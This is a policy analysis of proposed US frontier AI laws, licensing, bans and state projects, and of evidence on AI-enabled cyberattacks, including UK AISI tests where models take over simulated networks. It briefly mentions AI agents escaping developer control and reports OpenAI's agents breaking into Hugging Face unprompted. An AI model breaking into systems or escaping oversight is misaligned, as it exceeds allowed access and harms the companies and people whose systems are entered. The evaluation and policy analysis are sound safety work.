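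Anthropic has several interests in the outcome. The law would bind it and its competitors, the government had already suspended its models once, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court when it published the paper, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. These interests don't all favor the same policy, and a company that only wanted to avoid interference would be unlikely to propose letting a judge suspend its product. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

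In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". It includes evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports that readers can compare, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would enforce standards through the government's purchasing power. A response with the same title, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), objects that the duties in the blueprint form a sequence, in which the most important steps depend on others that OpenAI doesn't spell out. For example, an official can't make a contract depend on passing an audit until someone has decided what counts as a pass.

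Two Democrats have also proposed bills, Representative Ted Lieu an AI Kill Switch Act and Senator Mark Warner a SAFE AI Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

The table compares the order with the two proposals that would let the government suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. The details of Anthropic's draft come from press and law-firm accounts.

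| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Nobody, under this order | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Trigger | Cyber capability above a set level leads to a voluntary review | "Present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
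| Proof | Classified tests | Preliminary determination at first, "adequate evidence" at a hearing, written finding for a final order | Accounts give no standard |
| Speed | Up to 30 days of testing before trusted partners get access | Takes effect when served | Depends on the judge |
| Challenge | Developer can decline to take part | Hearing decided within 30 days of a request; court review after a final order | Judge considers the case before any suspension |

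### A $600 million attack on regional banks

Suppose that a month before a developer plans to release a model, tests suggest that a small group could use it to break into several regional banks and cause $600 million of damage. Nobody would be killed or injured. If that estimate is accurate, neither of the bills nor the June order would let the state stop the release.

The order might still be useful. The NSA's director could designate the model because designation depends on cyber capability, not on the size of the damage. If the developer cooperated, officials could spend up to 30 days testing the model and help choose regional banks as early users, so that the banks could repair the flaws before others got the model. If the developer refused, the order would give officials no way to delay the release.

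Under the FRONTIER Act, this kind of harm qualifies, but the damage is $400 million below the threshold. The Secretary couldn't count the fall in the banks' share prices, because the bill excludes lost equity value. Two separate attacks causing $600 million in damage each wouldn't qualify, because the damage has to come from a single incident, though the government's lawyers might argue that a coordinated campaign was one incident.

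The Secretary has a better argument if the $600 million is an average. Suppose the testers expect an attack to cause $500 million of damage with 90 per cent probability and $1.5 billion with 10 per cent probability, perhaps because the banks share a supplier that could fail. The average is 0.9 × $500 million + 0.1 × $1.5 billion = $600 million, but an attack would have a one-in-ten chance of passing the $1 billion threshold. The bill requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of damage above that threshold, not an average above it, so the Secretary could reasonably claim the power to act if 10 per cent counts as material. The bill doesn't give a percentage. The same argument might work before a judge under Anthropic's draft, although the word "imminent" could be a greater obstacle.

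The two texts also differ in which other powers they would leave the government. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the FRONTIER Act. A $600 million risk isn't catastrophic under the bill's definition, so officials could still use any other law that fitted the case. Oddly, they might have more freedom to improvise against this risk than against a catastrophic one. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. If the final wording were that broad, no federal official could stop this model.

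OpenAI's procurement gate might let the government refuse to buy the model, but the attackers could still use it. The European Commission is in a stronger position, at least in its own market, because its power to restrict a model depends on "systemic risk" rather than a fixed damage figure.

### Is a billion dollars the right threshold?

The News International notes that the thresholds in Anthropic's draft are high and were written by a company the law would regulate. But Business Today points out that the draft mirrors SB 53, which California's elected legislators passed, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act chose the same figures. California had earlier considered a lower threshold in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed after much of the industry had opposed it. That bill used $500 million in damage for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the hypothetical attack on the banks would have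 crossed that threshold.

A high threshold protects developers and their customers from mistakes. If a model earned its developer $10 billion a year, a 45-day provisional order would cost the company about $1.2 billion in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders provides no compensation, whereas the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the government to pay for damage when it took back nuclear material. Society would lose less than the company, since many customers could switch to another model for a few weeks. Still, a government that could suspend a model over a $10 million risk would often do more harm than good.

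This explains why there should be a threshold but not why it should be $1 billion. Baker Botts observes that no incident in the leading laboratories' recent disclosures caused that much damage. But computer attacks can do so without advanced AI. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. The threshold isn't absurdly high, but it doesn't account for who bears the loss. A $600 million loss would fall below it whether the victims were the country's largest banks, which could absorb the loss, or a few regional ones, which might fail. A legislature could instead let officials act when a model threatens to interrupt payments, power or hospital care for a given number of people. That rule would be closer to what people fear, but officials would find it harder to estimate how many people would be affected than to estimate the damage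 from a theft.

### Would a judge be too slow?

Anyone can copy an open-weight model within minutes of its release, so a ruling the next day would come too late. An AI agent that has escaped its developer's control can also do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare their filings. The FRONTIER Act therefore lets the Secretary act before a ruling.

In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. In its June paper, Anthropic listed two remedies for imminent risks: a fast-tracked lawsuit, or a provisional measure that would lapse if a court didn't uphold it in time. The second resembles the FRONTIER Act's method, but the court would get involved earlier. Accounts of the October draft mention only the request to a judge.

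Finding and reporting a danger may take longer than the judge does. Under both texts, an evaluator has up to 72 hours to report a danger after finding it, and finding it may take weeks. A judge has time to read the test results if the developer must share them some time before release. But if the developer can finish testing on Monday and publish the weights on Tuesday, even the Secretary will probably be too late. A short compulsory wait between the tests and the release, perhaps two weeks, would do more to help the government act in time than removing the judge. It would also delay every developer, including those with harmless models, so it makes most sense for open-weight releases and for models that score highly on tests of dangerous skills.

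Letting the Secretary issue a provisional order, which a judge would review within a few days, would address both complaints better than either text does. The state could act on the first day, and the company wouldn't have to wait six weeks to reach a court.

### Replacing state laws

Both texts would override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for frontier models. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of the FRONTIER Act. Critics don't want to trade existing state laws for a federal one that an administration friendly to the industry might not enforce. Business Today reports that Democrats have largely resisted such proposals, while technology groups complain about the cost of following different rules in each state.

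On paper, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 in several respects. Developers would have to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which California's law doesn't require. Fines for breaking the reporting and audit rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could sue to collect them. States could also keep enforcing laws that don't single out AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on public nuisance and unfair competition, could probably continue. It is less clear whether California could give itself the emergency shutdown power that Newsom's experts recommended, because the bill doesn't list shutdowns among the areas closed to the states.

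The bill gives large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks but sets no similar delay for overriding state law. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its rule on frameworks up to a year before the federal one applied. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

In June Anthropic wrote that Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own paper. The company can argue that its October draft meets this test, but the draft would replace state laws, and Bullock considers its power to stop a model weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets similar conditions and adds that the government must always keep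 the authority to act when private evaluators fail. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to meeting that last condition, because the Secretary could suspend a model without waiting for an evaluator's report or a judge's permission.

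## Permission before building: licences, bans and state ownership

An order to stop a model can come too late, because a thief may have copied the weights during training or the developer's AI agents may have escaped during testing. Under a licensing law, the developer needs officials' approval before it starts building. Some members of Congress would go further and permanently ban AI that outperforms people at most things, and a few writers want governments to build the most advanced models themselves. China already requires companies to get permission before they offer AI services to the public, but not before they train a model.

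### How a licence would work

Take a company that plans to train a model on 10,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly what a leading chip of 2023 manages in practice. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the run would use

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

If the law set its threshold at 10²⁵, this company would have to apply for a licence. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $14 million, so the law would reach well beyond the few largest developers. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the company could run the same chips for almost ten months before it needed a licence.

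The developer would apply for the licence because it plans the training run. But a large data centre is easier to find than a company planning a run, so a sensible law would also forbid data centre owners to start a job of this size until the customer produced a licence. The law would also have to cover anyone who bought the finished weights or trained them further.

At this stage officials would judge the company's precautions. The company would have to show who could copy the weights, what would happen if a spy bribed one of those people, and how it kept its test systems away from the open internet. Officials could run background checks on the staff, as the FBI does for people who handle dangerous pathogens, and require the company to name a manager with the authority to halt the training run. The company would also say which dangerous abilities it would test for during training, how often,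 and what result would make it stop.

After training, the developer would need a second permission to release the model, and perhaps to let its own staff use it widely. By then it might have spent a billion dollars with the state's approval, and it would press hard to get that permission. The Atomic Energy Commission faced the same pressure over finished reactors.

Inspectors would check that the company kept its promises. Inspectors employed by the licensing agency wouldn't depend on the company for their next contract, but the agency would have to recruit them from an industry that pays far more.

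A licence would cover a particular model at particular sites, and the company would apply again before it moved the weights, trained the model much further or connected it to tools that let it act alone. The rules would need to let developers make urgent repairs first and report them afterwards. If the company broke the licence conditions, the agency could suspend the licence and make the company switch the model off. Withdrawing a model permanently is harder, because an inspector who watches a company delete a file can't prove that nobody kept a copy.

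That leaves the models that companies trained before the law took effect. Letting them all stay in use would reward companies that had rushed to finish before the deadline, but switching them all off would cut off hospitals and banks that depended on them. A temporary licence, lasting perhaps a year while the developer applied for a full one, would be a reasonable compromise, although it would do nothing about open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

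### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills were still in committee in November.

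The permanent ban would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing two kinds of AI. The sponsors' press release, reposted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes the first as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The second is AI capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

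The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

A temporary halt would apply to "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. The Standard reports that developers couldn't train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the halt, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. Read literally, this would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to refuse a newly discovered dangerous request. The sponsors could allow safety repairs, but companies would be tempted to describe other improvements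 as repairs.

The halt would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That could take years, because hardly any government department is ever fully staffed and a Department of Artificial Intelligence would have few people to inherit. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, took most of its staff from existing agencies and opened about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002. A president who wanted the halt to continue could also be slow to nominate a secretary. If the sponsors mean the halt to be temporary, they should set an end date or a minimum number of staff.

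After the halt, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, much as under the two-step licence described above. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them.

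Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended to build a superintelligence. The sponsors compare the sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other people could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could forfeit its assets and intellectual property or face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

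The best argument for banning superintelligence rather than licensing it is that licensing depends on knowing what evidence would justify approval. For a drug, that evidence comes from a trial, but nobody knows what would show that people could keep control of a system that outperformed them at most things. If officials had a procedure for approving such a system anyway, companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would press them to use it.

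The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill. The engineer, who was speaking for himself, thought "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

This argument supports the permanent ban better than the halt. The research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, and none of them was a superintelligence. The halt makes more sense as a way to stop companies from getting close to superintelligence while the rules are unfinished.

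### Defining what nobody may build

The definition in the sponsors' press release doesn't specify whose abilities count as "human cognitive performance". Officials might test a model on 100 kinds of mental work and find that it beats a typical adult at 80 of them but the best specialist at only 15. The developer may have committed a crime if the standard is the typical adult, but the model is far from the legal threshold if the standard is the best specialist.

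Small changes in wording matter. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that would "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release three weeks later dropped "match or". A model exactly as good as people would have been illegal under the first wording but might be legal under the second. At least one law firm seems to have trouble with the definition too. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) defines superintelligence under the bill by abilities such as speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without permission, which sound more like the precursor characteristics.

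Those characteristics are the more immediate problem. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is largely right. The sponsors argue that AI can already get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research into smarter AI, and an ordinary chatbot can certainly deceive people. Tom's Guide thinks the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but executives who could face 20 years in prison would want more certainty than that.

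Supporters can reply that Congress often leaves hard-to-define terms to an expert agency, as it did with reactor safety. The department could set a test and a score for each trait. That works fairly well for licensing, where a borderline case usually leads to delay. It works less well for a serious crime, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to tell people what it forbids. A developer also learns much of what a model can do only after training it. Developers can calculate compute beforehand, so Congress could reserve prison for people who train above the threshold without a licence or ignore an order to stop, and let the department decide which models are too capable.

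### What a halt would freeze

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, called the ban "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. Casar responded to such worries by saying that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. He has a point about specialised programs such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and used far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But the halt would delay better general-purpose models, which scientists also use, and nobody can say which discoveries that would delay.

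A halt would also preserve much of the industry's ranking on the day it began. A company with a model on the market could go on selling it, while a newcomer with a better one couldn't release it. But the leaders would have paid for chips and data centres they couldn't use for new training runs, and smaller firms could catch up a little by improving models below the threshold. Supporters would accept some loss of competition among the most advanced models, because they think the danger lies there. Congress could limit the leaders' advantage by making every company apply for a charter by the same date, including those whose models were already in use.

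Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American halt without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement, and the sponsors want export controls to slow other countries, but American companies would have to stop immediately. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", would regard that as giving up the race. Supporters could answer that American companies built many of the leading models, so a halt would leave foreign rivals with less to copy or steal. This helps only while those rivals can't do the same work themselves.

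Even people who want strong rules disagree about this bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

### Rival plans in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licences for advanced AI in a 2023 outline. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 is milder. It would give the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers who didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill's text on Congress.wiki counts anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system as a developer, so a company that bought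 a finished model would also have to comply.

Developers would have to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but the bill sets no score that the model must reach, so a company that cooperated fully could still release a model with alarming results. Officials would use what they learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress. Under the bill, they would also consider options as drastic as nationalisation if superintelligence seems likely. This approach would suit a legislature that expects to need strong powers but wants evidence first.

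Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill and also plans his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring's description, which is based on news reports, the act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until federal safeguards were in place. Employees could face criminal penalties for deploying an unauthorised system or disabling its safeguards. Deploying a model that destroyed a civilian population would become a "crime against humanity". Khanna's ban addresses the fear of losing control of AI more directly than a compute threshold does. But programmers at AI companies already use AI for much of their work, so he would have to define when that help becomes self-improvement.

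Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a U.S. Senate seat in Michigan in November, would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and require companies to report breaches. He wants an independent safety agency rather than a cabinet department. Congress has traditionally protected the heads of such agencies from dismissal by the president, though the Supreme Court has been weakening that protection.

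In March, Sanders had introduced a blunter measure, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Officials can see a building site more easily than a training run. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, and the moratorium would also delay buildings meant for ordinary computing.

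### What the midterms changed

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and can demand documents from AI companies. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". The new members include El-Sayed, California's Scott Wiener and Michigan's William Lawrence, who called for a pause on AI development during his campaign.

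It is less clear what voters wanted. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but the question did not separate the two. Crowell & Moring count more than 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres, while Landes counts about 33 out of roughly 45. He points out that those voters mostly cared about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. Their votes may not reflect any opinion about superintelligence.

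A licensing law would need Republican support. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote. President Trump can also veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. His June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. It can't bind Congress, but it suggests he would veto a licensing bill. Some Democrats might not vote for one either, and The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* doubts how many moderates will support the ban.

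Narrower measures are more likely to become law. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and Democrats could attach a reporting duty or money for testing to a spending bill that Trump was reluctant to veto. A licence to train is unlikely before 2029 unless a disaster changes many minds, as thalidomide did for drug regulation. Even if Congress overrode a veto, Trump would choose the officials who ran the licensing system.

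### China's registration system

In China, a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot or image generator capable of influencing public opinion must first assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Officially, the company only files information, but in practice it needs the CAC to accept the filing before it launches, so the system works much like a licence to release.

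The company submits its own assessment, along with material such as its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials can then test the service themselves. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks for companies to check, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and the theft of business secrets.

Under the standard, a company must test its model on at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The company must also test it on 300 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 15. The second test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that won't discuss politics at all.

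The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. It publishes the names of services that pass but not the number it turns down, so outsiders can't work out how strict it is.

China's registration system does little of what an American licence would be meant to do. It doesn't cover research, or models that a company keeps for itself or offers only abroad, so a developer can train a very capable model without registering it. The registration tests mainly cover what a chatbot tells the public, and none of the 31 risks they check for concerns a model's ability to break into computers. A Chinese governance framework from 2025 does discuss loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance rather than a registration requirement.

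DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built strong models under this system, which is good evidence that requiring permission before release needn't destroy an AI industry. It is much weaker evidence about requiring permission before training. An official can read 600 answers in a few days, but finding out whether a model could help someone shut down a power grid is much harder. American officials couldn't copy the political tests because the Constitution protects free speech. Those tests also show that a state can use its power to grant permission for purposes other than safety.

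### A government project

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies including Anthropic, suggested in the Financial Times in 2023 that experts should work on the most powerful AI only inside a highly secure facility, which he called an "island". It would be illegal for anyone else to try to build such AI, and companies could sell the results only after the experts had proved them safe. Hogarth wanted to end the race that made every company feel it had to hurry. He later chaired the British taskforce that became UK AISI.

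Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government should take charge of the most advanced AI work for national security reasons. He expected this to happen by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies couldn't protect their model weights from Chinese spies, and that no company head should command something as powerful as a superintelligence. He also argued that a single project with a secure lead would have time to spend some months on safety. He didn't think the state had to buy the companies, since they could work for it as arms manufacturers do.

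These proposals are easy to confuse with large subsidies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AI that matches or surpasses people, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. It wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI companies. The contracts would give the companies more money but leave them in private hands, and the commission's aim was to win the race that Hogarth wanted to stop.

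Under a licence, private companies own the models and the state judges them. A company denied a licence can go to court, and if one company is careless, customers can move to another. A state monopoly makes the state both builder and judge, a conflict of duties similar to the one the Atomic Energy Commission had. The monopoly could stop domestic companies from racing each other and put all the weights under military guard. But an official who thought the project unsafe would have to report it to his own employer, and no rival laboratory could expose its mistakes.

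Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2024 that a single Western project would probably be a bad idea. They mainly feared that it would give too much power to whoever ran it. They were also unsure that it would improve security, since one large project would be an obvious target for spies. And they were unsure that it would slow the race, since China might respond by speeding up.

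The state would also have to acquire the companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Anthropic alone, at its expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, could cost roughly as much as the federal deficit for the first 11 months of fiscal 2026, as given by Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary that doubts Washington could run even a regulator. The government could spend much less by banning private training above a threshold and hiring the companies' staff, although shareholders would probably sue.

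A public project doesn't have to be a monopoly. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued in 2024 that the US government should build its own AI for national security, so that it wouldn't depend on a few powerful companies with their own interests. Such a project could train officials to understand frontier models well enough to inspect those built by others. The government would still need to require licences or issue stop orders to keep private companies from building something dangerous.

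## What AI adds to attacks on governments, banks and power grids

People who argue for controls against misuse assume that models give attackers help they would otherwise lack. Tests can show whether a model can break into a computer network, and investigators may find that a criminal used one, but the criminal might have got in without it. Researchers call the extra help a model gives an attacker "uplift". They can't measure it directly in a real attack because they can't rerun the attack without the AI.

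Uplift can mean that AI lets an attacker do something he couldn't do before, or that it makes something he could already do faster and less expensive. The evidence for each kind of uplift is quite different for governments, banks, power grids and biological weapons.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The British government's testing body, UK AISI, builds imitation computer networks and tells a model to take them over. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

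The institute also uses shorter puzzles that each test a single skill. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level ones. No model could complete any of those before April 2025.

A second imitation network, "Cooling Tower", contains an industrial control system, the equipment that runs machinery in a factory or power station. It has only 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so this was a poor test of its skill with industrial equipment. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10.

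Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time could easily score 3 in one set of ten and 6 in the next, so the improvement on the company network may be partly luck. Completing Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of progress, since no model had done it before.

An attacker may not need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. On a real network, though, a failed attempt can alert the owner, who may then lock the attacker out. The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the testers didn't penalise a model for actions that would have set off alarms. They also gave the model access to the network, so it didn't have to break in from outside.

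AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. A hospital with a single technician may be a weak target, but a large bank probably isn't. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which suggests that frontier models can also get into real companies, although no attacker had sent them.

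Some people think Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos can do, and it had a commercial reason to. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but both models could be dangerous. Exaggeration by Anthropic also can't explain the British results, because a government body ran those tests itself.

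AI models are quickly becoming able to complete longer hacking tasks. The institute's estimates for hacking are close to those of METR, the research nonprofit, whose figures imply that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If hacking kept to that rate, models that could do tasks taking an expert 20 hours would be followed a year later by models that could do tasks taking about 145 hours (20 × 2^(12/4.2)). The trend may not last, and the tests would need to include defenders to show what it means for a real network.

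### The attack on Britain's benefits department

An attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) came to light on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026. The department spends more than any other British government department and pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. As a precaution, it took down several online services, including those for the state pension and universal credit, the main benefit for working-age people. On Saturday it confirmed that the cause was deliberate, "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, Associated Press).

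Payments continued as normal. The department put 600 extra staff on its phone lines for people who couldn't use the website, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on Monday 30 November that the attack's "speed and nature" indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Later in the same answer he went further and said, "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office was more cautious that day, saying that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. The minister in charge of the department, Pat McFadden, told Parliament that his officials believed the attack was malicious and that AI tools had enabled it.

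Martin (2026) points out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the government hasn't named a suspect or said which agency made the assessment. It also hasn't explained whether the AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Burnham said there was no evidence "at this point" that the attackers had taken personal data, but some of the affected systems held such data and the investigation was still going on. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against mistaking the assessment for a completed forensic finding.

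Speed is weak evidence of AI. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer, a tiny program with no intelligence, infected about 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. The "nature" of the activity could be better evidence, because software that adapts each attempt to the result of the last leaves a different trail from a worm that repeats itself. Investigators with the department's records may have seen signs of such adaptation. Burnham could well be right, but outsiders can't check the claim.

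The government also had political reasons to emphasise AI. Burnham used the attack to argue for an international agreement on keeping AI under human control. And an attack that used a frightening new technology is less embarrassing than one that exploited an old fault. In January the government had admitted that its approach to its own computer security had failed, and that it couldn't meet its 2030 target for securing every public body against known weaknesses.

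Even if the attackers did use AI, nobody has shown that they needed it. State-backed hackers have broken into government systems for decades. In 2015, years before language models could write working programs, the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen the personal records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

### Old weaknesses at a lower price

Two days before the DWP attack, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency that helps organisations defend their computers, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that professional security testers developed to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. It connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools, so the model can select a tool and use the result to select the next step. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that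 compromised the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex.

The UK's cyber agency found that these AI programs work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The programs are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although their makers may fix that (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 computers running them, some of which may belong to legitimate testers (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*).

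The agency's annual review for the year to 31 August 2026 supports the same conclusion. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant. None of the AI use it observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a summary by a technology trade association. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of valid accounts. These figures end just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks began, so next year's may differ.

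Even without enabling new kinds of attack, AI can put more targets at risk by making existing attacks cheaper. Suppose an attempt to break into a small clinic costs a criminal $5,000 in skilled work and has a one-in-fifty chance of earning a $100,000 ransom (all the figures are invented). On average he takes in 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 per attempt and loses $3,000, so he leaves small clinics alone. If an AI model cuts the cost of an attempt to $50, he makes an average profit of $1,950 and has a reason to try every clinic in the country, using weaknesses he could always have exploited.

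By the same arithmetic, basic repairs can make the attack unprofitable again. If the clinic fixes its most obvious faults and the chance of success falls to one in 5,000, the average takings drop to $20 per attempt. Each attempt costs $50, so the criminal loses money even with AI. This is a good argument for resilience, provided that somebody pays for the repairs.

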